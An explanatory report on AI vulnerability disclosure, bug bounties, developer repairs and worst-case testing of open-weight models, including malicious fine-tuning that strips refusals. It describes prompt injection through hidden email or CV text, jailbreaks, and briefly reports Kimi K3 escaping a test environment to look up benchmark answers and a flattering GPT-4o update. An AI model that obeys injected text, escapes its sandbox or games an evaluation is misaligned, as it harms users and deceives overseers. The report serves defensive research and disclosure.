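The researcher should keep the full transcript unless the model produces sexual images of children. Even saving or sending that evidence may be a crime, so she should stop and follow the guidance of the responsible authority in her country.

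### Where to send the report

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found 96 AI vendors that published neither a disclosure policy nor an email address for security reports. Another seven refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor, for example, excluded attacks on its AI systems from its bug programme. Many of the surveyed companies use AI in their own products, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one may have to report it to the model's developer, who can't change the product.

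Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had between seven fields (OpenAI's, at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Even the longer forms often didn't ask for useful information. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two forms asked whether the flaw was already public, which is one of the first things a triage team needs to know.

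Their own system, FLARE-AI, tries to replace this paperwork with one form. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report that software can read, which reporters can download or send to the developers, security agencies and databases they choose. The system does not store reports by default, so it doesn't build up a collection of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

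FLARE-AI's design drew on advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. Companies may still not read the reports they receive, and the trials don't show that FLARE-AI makes people report more flaws or helps developers repair them sooner. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave measuring those effects to future work.

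### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws that fall within a company's stated scope. The table compares five programmes and lists the highest reward each advertised in 2025. Companies change these rewards often.

| Programme | What it pays for | Participation and secrecy | Highest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional security flaws in its products and API | Public; allows publication | $100,000 |
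| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Public | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI private campaigns | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) for chosen harms, such as biological weapons | By application, under a confidentiality agreement | $25,000 |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests | By invitation | $25,000 |
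| Google AI bounty | Three of four categories of prompt attack; harmful content goes to a separate channel | Public; allows publication | $30,000 |

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March for problems that its security bounty did not cover. The public program pays for prompts that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, but it excludes general jailbreaks. A researcher who gets dangerous advice out of the model may therefore have to wait for a private campaign to earn a reward. OpenAI has a practical reason to exclude jailbreaks. They are common and rarely have one clear fix, so paying for each would be expensive and would overwhelm the staff who read the reports.

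The safety bounty also requires that an attack on an agent work at least 50% of the time. This spares staff from investigating attacks that worked by chance, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who can send a victim ten emails, each with a 20% chance of hijacking her assistant, has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A developer should accept reports of attacks below the 50% threshold, even if it pays less for them.

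It is also hard to show with only a few trials that the success rate is above the threshold. A researcher who sees 11 successes in 20 trials has measured a rate of 55%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. With 124 successes in 200 trials, the range narrows to about 55% to 69%, all of it above the threshold.

### The repairs open to a developer

The developer of a closed model can change the model, the software around it, or who may use it. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

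| Repair | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Can shut out researchers and other honest users | Poor; attackers open new accounts |
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | Can affect unrelated answers | Poor against a determined attacker |
| Add or tighten a filter | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Good against the reported technique, weaker against new ones |
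| Reduce what the product can do | Hours to weeks | Customers lose a feature or some convenience | Good, because it does not depend on the model's judgement |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Can change unrelated behaviour | Better than a filter alone, but attackers find new methods |
| Withdraw the model or restore an old version | Hours to a day | Customers lose the new model, or the service altogether | Complete while it lasts |

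Developers often use several of these fixes in turn. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version.

Limiting what a product can do is often the best repair for prompt injection. If an assistant needs the user's approval to send a file to a new address, hidden text in an email may still fool the model, but it can no longer get the file sent without the user's agreement. Google and OpenAI made a similar repair when they restricted the API settings that outsiders could use to work out a model's width.

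Filters are quicker but can annoy the people they are meant to protect. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, written in June 2026, describes Fable 5's protections against hacking as so aggressive that people joked about them. The signatories wanted to use the model for defensive work. A developer that judges a filter only by the attacks it stops will tend to make it too strict.

### A repair from report to publication

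This invented case shows how failure rates before and after a repair can mislead. A researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant forward a private file. On January 11, she tests this using two accounts of her own, and the assistant forwards the file in 124 of 200 trials. She also writes ten rewordings of the text and tries each 20 times. On January 13, she reports the flaw and proposes to publish 90 days later, on April 13.

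The developer reproduces the flaw on January 20, in 117 of 200 trials. The difference from her result is small enough that it could be due to chance. The developer adds a filter on January 22 and releases a retrained model with a looser filter on March 20. Both times, it also runs 400 ordinary emails through the assistant.

| | Before the repair | With the filter | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
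| Reported text | 124 of 200 (62%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0 of 200 |
| Ten rewordings | 110 of 200 (55%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Harmless emails blocked | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 5 of 400 (1.3%) |

If the developer had retested only the reported text, it would have announced that the filter stopped 99% of attacks. Even the 23% average for the rewordings is too reassuring. Suppose nearly all of the 46 failures came from three of the ten rewordings, which still worked about three times in four. An attacker who found one of those three would have a better attack than the original. Retest results should therefore include a separate failure rate for each rewording.

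The filter also blocked seven times as many harmless emails as before. If the assistant read a million emails a day, the filter would wrongly block about 30,000 more of them. That may be acceptable for two months but not permanently.

The researcher should withhold some rewordings until the retest so that the developer can't train on all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the zero in the last column is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. On April 13 she publishes the table, the dates and a general description of the flaw, but not the hidden text.

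Publishing a flaw can carry legal risks even after the developer has fixed it. A researcher who learned something in confidence, or isn't sure whether she did, should consult a lawyer before publishing.

### One change for every customer

The repair of Fable 5 was less orderly. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, before Anthropic had a repair in place, and Anthropic switched both products off for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the order followed a US company's warning to senior officials and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. *Policy Pulse* reported that access had reopened in early July.

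Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier measures the same thing as the first row of the invented table. Customers would also want to know how well the classifier handles rewordings and how many more harmless requests it blocks.

Central control also let Anthropic stop all use of the model within hours and later give every customer the same repair without anyone having to install anything. But customers who had never misused Fable 5 lost access to it for about three weeks because of a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

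The developer doesn't have to tell customers about a repair, because they don't have to install it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not clearly identify their model versions or say when they changed filters and other components. A researcher may return to a flaw and find it gone, with no way to show that it existed. Other researchers can't repeat her experiment, and a customer whose product starts behaving differently can't tell whether a safety repair is the cause.

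A developer could solve much of this by publishing a dated list of changes that describes each repair in general terms. It could also confirm in writing that it reproduced a reported flaw in a named version, and keep that version available to testers for a few months. Leaving a version with a serious flaw online is dangerous, so the developer would have to restrict it to people it has approved.

Customers also depend on one company to decide which flaws to repair first. The company may fix a flaw that embarrasses it before one that harms a small group of users whose language few of its staff speak. Outsiders can press for a different order only if they can find the flaws, and the company can make that harder. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused external safety testing, in the same week that OpenAI gave its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for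 hacking ability.

### Flaws that several developers share

An attack on one company's model often works on others. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and some train on one another's outputs. Prompt injection, for example, affects language models in general.

A developer that learns of a shared flaw has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on, even when other models could plausibly have the same flaw, so the researcher has to notify other developers herself. To notify Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and MITRE, she would have to fill in at least 45 fields across their forms. FLARE-AI would require six, although some recipients would probably ask her for more information.

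Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20. The researcher can reduce this risk by testing which models have the flaw, as far as their terms of use allow, then sending the details only to the developers of those models. The researcher can send other developers a general warning.

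She also needs one publication date for all the developers. If the fastest developer announced its repair as soon as it was ready, attackers could learn enough from the announcement to try the same attack on slower developers' models. Waiting for the slowest would let one company delay publication for everyone. CERT already coordinates such dates for software. It could set a deadline for a shared AI flaw and extend it only for a developer that shows real progress. When an open-weight model has the same flaw, some copies will still be unrepaired on any date CERT chooses, which is another reason to publish the failure rates without the attack.

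## Testing an open-weight model before and after release

The developer of a closed model can test it with its safeguards on, because customers will use it that way. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to assume that some users will run the model without filters and train away its refusals, so it needs to test the most dangerous version that a capable adversary could make from the published files. It also has to find the worst problems before release, because it cannot withdraw the model afterward.

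*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of recent open models had estimated harm with an easier test, which measured how often the model refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate describes only the version they published. For example, the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored zero on a test of long written answers about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to comply and to make better use of a web browser, the copy scored higher than human experts.

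### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, and the study covers the larger one. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers played this role themselves, training the model with OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

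They first removed the model's refusals. The altered model complied with nearly every unsafe request and did about as well as before on general science questions. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

The researchers compared the model with one closed model and three open-weight ones. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which attackers could already download.

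| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Hacking puzzles from security competitions | Worse | Not compared |
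| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. Worst-case versions of those models would probably have scored higher than the scores in the table.

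The comparison with o3 supports the release only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below "High", and by then the company was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The researchers may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can keep the weights indefinitely and try again with more data, the hazardous documents, and better tools as they become available.

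Training gpt-oss for hacking raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and its failures were mostly general ones such as bad time management and giving up too soon. Allowing more attempts would have helped more. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would be feasible when searching open-source code for bugs on a private computer, but would probably set off alarms when attacking a live network.

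A more basic problem with asking only what a release adds to existing open models is that small increases add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the last, the best available score rises by 30 points, though each release added little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

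### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the study before the release. METR could only make recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The early results it saw came from a different model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss.

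METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Protective measures | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine. The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed and did not count. METR counted the other five urgent ones as adopted.

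The review had at least one clear effect on the evidence. o3 had already beaten the experts in three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It had not done so in ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory procedures, so its place below "High" seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked for more checks on it, and OpenAI fixed an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran every model.

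The partly addressed recommendation asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers of the study can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but not how far either model was from the thresholds for "High".

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. The part of METR's post about the missing criteria originally mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove this. METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed. The footnote is a good example of how to report a redaction, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI had weakened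 or dropped something about its thresholds between the two versions.

### How quickly the comparison went out of date

The study describes August 2025 well enough but is too dated for judging a release now. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, later compared gpt-oss with a newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, which uses known security flaws in web applications, against 42.2% for gpt-oss. But gpt-oss still led on the competition puzzles in Cybench, by 49.5% to 40.0%.

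In OpenAI's study, no model had got through a simulated network without hints. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two studies used different networks, and Kimi K3's had no active defenders, but completing such an attack without help still shows much greater capability than the models in OpenAI's study had.

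The rising level also weakens OpenAI's test. A developer that compares its new model with the best open one available will usually find that the release adds little, because so much is already available. An absolute threshold doesn't have this weakness, so it is even more unfortunate that OpenAI kept its threshold secret.

The method has stayed more useful than the numbers. Government testers still mostly examine open-weight models as released. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it did not try to bring out the models' full abilities, so its results probably underestimate them slightly. A developer can estimate those full abilities by fine-tuning its own model for the worst case before release.

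### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If attackers can train refusals away, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents likely to teach biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training data by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that this rule would have discarded. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

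The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept from them. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards in a few hundred steps or fewer. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The attack still took little compute. By the usual rule of thumb (six arithmetic operations per weight for each token), training a model this small on 300 million tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or perhaps ten hours on one modern GPU. The attacker in OpenAI's study could use tens of thousands of times as much. The experiment shows that filtering considerably increases the compute an attack needs, but it doesn't show that an attacker with far more compute would fail.

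The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. None of the defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

That gap is important because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered gpt-oss's gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, which supplies the model with outside information. Filtering would leave a model that complies with a dangerous request but has to look up the answer. This still protects against people who can't find or recognise good sources, but gives much less protection against those who can.

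OpenAI had tried a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss. Besides removing some hazardous text, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had the full datasets, after training both to stop refusing, and they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data on a topic probably leaves most of its facts in what remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document. However, their models were small and weak, and they tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, with harmless multiple-choice questions. A large model might use the general biology it keeps to reconstruct more of what was removed.

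### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing data

Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in October 2026, on a far larger model. As its new Kimi K3.1 Pro improved during training, it also got better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

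It then measured the effect with an in-house test. The model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
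| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this. It shows that removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. For an attacker with a list of targets, a model that breaks into eight in ten is almost as useful as one that breaks into nine.

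Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model that has never read about a pathogen is missing facts, but a model that understands memory, compilers and operating systems can work out a good deal about exploits without having read about them. Moonshot could not remove that understanding without ruining the model's ability to program. The scores also don't measure resistance to tampering. Someone could fine-tune the released model on security material, and this would quite possibly restore most of the missing 9.5 points.

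Moonshot defends the release by saying that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outside testing supports part of this defence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks that were better defended than the older ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

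On one of the networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, this difference doesn't show that either model is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

Moonshot's comparison leaves out the safeguards, though. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, and the public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that block many hacking requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the institute "did not need to jailbreak or modify it", as quoted in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack cost about $42. The ability existed before November, but the general public could not freely use it until then. Moonshot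 reduced the model's hacking skill but apparently did not make it refuse hacking requests.

### Testing after release

Once the weights are public, a tester can examine the model and publish what she finds without an agreement with the developer. She can also keep the exact version she tested, so others can repeat her work years later.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows what testers gain from this, because the two institutes did it a few days before the weights came out and had to use a hosted copy, whose set-up limited them to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. To measure the full ability of the closed US models, the institutes needed versions with the safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide. K3, however, attempted the attacks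 despite its safeguards.

AISI's July tests of two models already released, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, ran into few obstacles. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering software, and the testers asked again a few times. They also found the open models cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI rated DeepSeek's model clearly below the best closed ones on these networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

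Low prices help outside testers just as much, but they would need a lot of hardware to run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Most outsiders therefore rent access from a host, which can add its own filters and settings.

This can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Anzen Research, which audited K3 after its release, found that rates of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its figures for refusals and knowledge partly measured the provider's filters rather than the model. Anzen published its logs and settings, so other testers can check which figures were affected. Anzen also found that K3 nearly always recognised that it was being tested. Having the weights doesn't solve that problem, but it lets researchers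 look for this recognition inside the model and try to suppress it.

Public records of flaws vary a lot in quality. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on whether a version of Kimi K2 would reproduce passages from its training data. The model passed six of nine trials. Three failures in nine are consistent with a true failure rate from about 8% to 70%, so the entry shows that the problem exists but very little about how common it is. The test also went through a commercial host, Together AI. However, the entry names the host and the exact version, so others can repeat the test with many more trials, such as 900.

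### Do many eyes make open models safer?

Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They argue that open weights likewise attract more testers, who find more flaws in AI models, which someone then repairs. Even in software, public scrutiny works unevenly. The Heartbleed bug remained in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two years, although anyone could have read the faulty code.

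There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws in open-weight models, especially in their safeguards. Che and colleagues could show the weaknesses of eight unlearning methods only because Meta had published the underlying weights. O'Brien and colleagues then left one of those methods, Tamper Attack Resistance, out of their own experiments, citing its cost and the weaknesses that Che's team and another had found. Without such work, developers might still believe their safeguards were much stronger than they are.

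Showing that the flaws get repaired is much harder. The share of reported flaws that a developer fixes, multiplied by the share of users who receive the fix, would settle the matter. The government evaluations measure abilities and refusals, and the AVID entry records a test result, but neither tracks what happened next. Constantin recounts that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had been public for weeks by then, so anything Moonshot learned from the episode could help only people who moved to a later version.

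A made-up example shows why the second share matters. Suppose a model has 100 flaws. If it is closed, outsiders find 20 and the developer repairs 15 of them for everyone. If it is open, outsiders find 60 and the developer repairs 45 in its next release, but only a third of users switch to it. On average, users of the open model are then protected from 15 flaws, the same number as users of the closed one, even though outsiders found three times as many. The users who didn't switch are worse off than before, because 60 of their model's flaws are now known.

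The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an outside evaluation that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety. This is weak evidence against the argument that outside scrutiny makes open-weight models safer, since Z.ai may simply have spent less on safety, and GLM-5.2 might have been worse without that scrutiny. But it does suggest that scrutiny can't replace the developer's own safety work.

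Attackers have the same access as testers. Those who only want the model to obey them don't need to find a flaw, because they can remove its refusals. Hidden flaws matter more when an honest deployer relies on the model to resist hostile text. If the recruiter scores CVs with an open-weight model, a candidate who learns which one can download it, try thousands of hidden messages at home until one works reliably, and then submit a single CV. With a closed model, the candidate would have to test the messages through an account, and the developer might notice the attempts and suspend the account.

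Some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. In 2023, a team led by Andy Zou used the internals of small open-weight models to compute strings of text that overcame their refusals. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the team could reach only through an API, but almost never on Claude 2. Closed developers have added many safeguards since then, so those success rates are a poor guide to current products. But the difference between the models shows that a closed developer can make its models more resistant to such attacks. It can collect the attacks that researchers publish for open models, test its own models against them before each release, and fix the weaknesses it finds.

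## Who repairs an open-weight model after release

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update from every user by restoring the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. OpenAI can publish a better version, but every existing copy keeps its flaws until whoever runs it replaces or repairs it. Repair therefore depends on a chain of parties, none of which controls all the copies.

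### What each party can do

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | Whom it can warn | What it cannot reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How it trained the model, its own test results, flaws that people report | Its own service and the next version | The hub, large hosts, registered users and the public | Copies on other people's machines |
| Download hub | Download counts, uploaders' accounts, declared links between models, results of file scans | The model's page and files | Visitors to the page, and uploaders of derived models | Files that people have already saved |
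| Hosting service | Which customers use which version | The copy it runs, with its filters and settings | Its customers | Other hosts and private copies |
| Modifier | Its own changes and training data | Its modified version | People who follow its page | The original model, and versions that others build from its own |
| Deployer | What the product does, what data it can touch, what users complain about | The version, filters and permissions in its product | Its users and its suppliers | Other deployers |
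| User | What the model did in one case | Their own use, or their own copy | The deployer, the developer and the public | Everyone else's copies |

The developer usually understands a flaw best but controls few of the affected copies. A deployer controls its own copy but may not know which model is inside a product it bought. The recruiter with the CV scorer, for example, might notice that a weak candidate scored high without knowing whose model produced the score.

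Some developers ask for a name and an email address before a download, which gives them a list of people to warn, but the list leaves out anyone who got the files from a colleague or another site. Warnings often don't reach developers either, because the organisations that receive flaw reports rarely share them, as Longpre and colleagues found.

### Software bugs and flaws in the weights

A bug in serving software, such as the one in vLLM, is the easiest to repair, because the update doesn't change how the model answers. After a quick check that nothing else breaks, a deployer has little reason to delay it.

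Flaws can also sit in the files that accompany or contain the weights. Many older models come in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code on the computer that opens the file. Converting them to safetensors, a newer format that stores only the numbers, removes this risk without changing the weights and takes little work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes other files that an attacker could tamper with, such as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the main files. Replacing the tampered file with a clean copy repairs the model.

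If the flaw is in the weights, the deployer can replace the model, put a filter around it or stop using it. Replacing the model is the most thorough option, but a retrained model may also answer ordinary requests differently. A hospital that spent months checking the old version would have to check the new one before switching. Adding a filter is quicker, but every deployer has to install its own.

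### How flaws pass to derived models

The best figures on inherited flaws concern unsafe files rather than bad behaviour. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026. Despite the public warnings, 3,757 of them appeared in the code of 5,040 projects on GitHub, where programmers share software. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the most-referenced model is one Hugging Face uses to test its own software, and some of the projects may be inactive.

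A flagged model, distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative, is more worrying. It had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects, and other people had fine-tuned 24 new models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safe file format. That repair takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's answers, so a repair that requires retraining will probably spread even more slowly.

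Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 derived models across the whole sample, and 43 of them (about 10%) also had flags. The true share with an inherited flaw could be well above 10%, because scanners had not checked most of distilbert-student's descendants. The count also leaves out models whose uploaders had not named the original. Programmers who used the flagged models seldom protected themselves. None of the recurring patterns in their code included a check on where the model came from, and some of the code turned on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

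Flaws in behaviour pass to fine-tuned models less predictably, because fine-tuning can add new weaknesses to the inherited ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test covers one version of a model, and that people who modify the model can remove its safeguards with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Nobody has to test the modified model before people use it, and each further upload makes it harder to tell who is accountable.

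*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats repair as a decision for the deployer, who finds a useful fine-tuned model on a public hub, often with an incomplete account of how it was made. The deployer can use it, block it or patch it. The paper proposes a patch that needs no further training, but doesn't claim that it restores all the safety lost in fine-tuning. It measured that loss on small models of one to two billion weights, chosen partly because their makers had documented them, so the sample may look better than the hub as a whole. Still, a patch that works on other people's fine-tuned models would help with copies that the original developer's replacement never reaches.

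A developer that learns of a flaw also can't list the models that have inherited it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare two models' weights to work out whether one descends from the other. Tracing every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and the methods don't yet handle models merged from several parents. Watermarks, which are identifying marks hidden in a model's weights or behaviour, can disappear after fine-tuning or compression.

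It is even harder to find out how long people keep old versions. Download counts don't measure how many copies are in use, and one automated system may download the same model every day. The GitHub figures show that flagged models stay in people's code despite warnings, but not for how long. Large hosts could fill much of this gap by publishing monthly usage figures for every version.

### What the EU AI Act requires

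The AI Act puts duties on a model's "provider", normally the organisation that develops it and releases it under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub, according to the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

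A licence that forbids commercial use, or that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, doesn't count as open-source for this purpose. A model also doesn't qualify if the developer charges for access to it. Half of the downloadable models in RedMonk's sample had restrictive licences, so many probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

The exemption complicates repair because it waives documents that a deployer would want when a flaw appears. The developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify for the exemption, which makes up for some of the loss. But a company integrating the model is not entitled to up-to-date documentation from the developer.

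None of the three exemptions applies to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life and report serious incidents, even after releasing the weights under an open licence.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Companies that build on a model also have a channel for complaints about its provider.

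The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could get the files removed from the developer's pages and put pressure on hosts in Europe, but the guidelines don't explain how a developer could recall a copy on a private server.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes over part of the developer's role if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

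For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is

(3 × 10²⁴) ÷ 3 = 10²⁴ operations.

A fine-tune that takes 10²¹ operations reaches only a thousandth of that, so by this test the modifier does not become the provider. The fine-tune is still a substantial project, because by the usual rule of thumb 10²¹ operations would train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.4 billion tokens of text.

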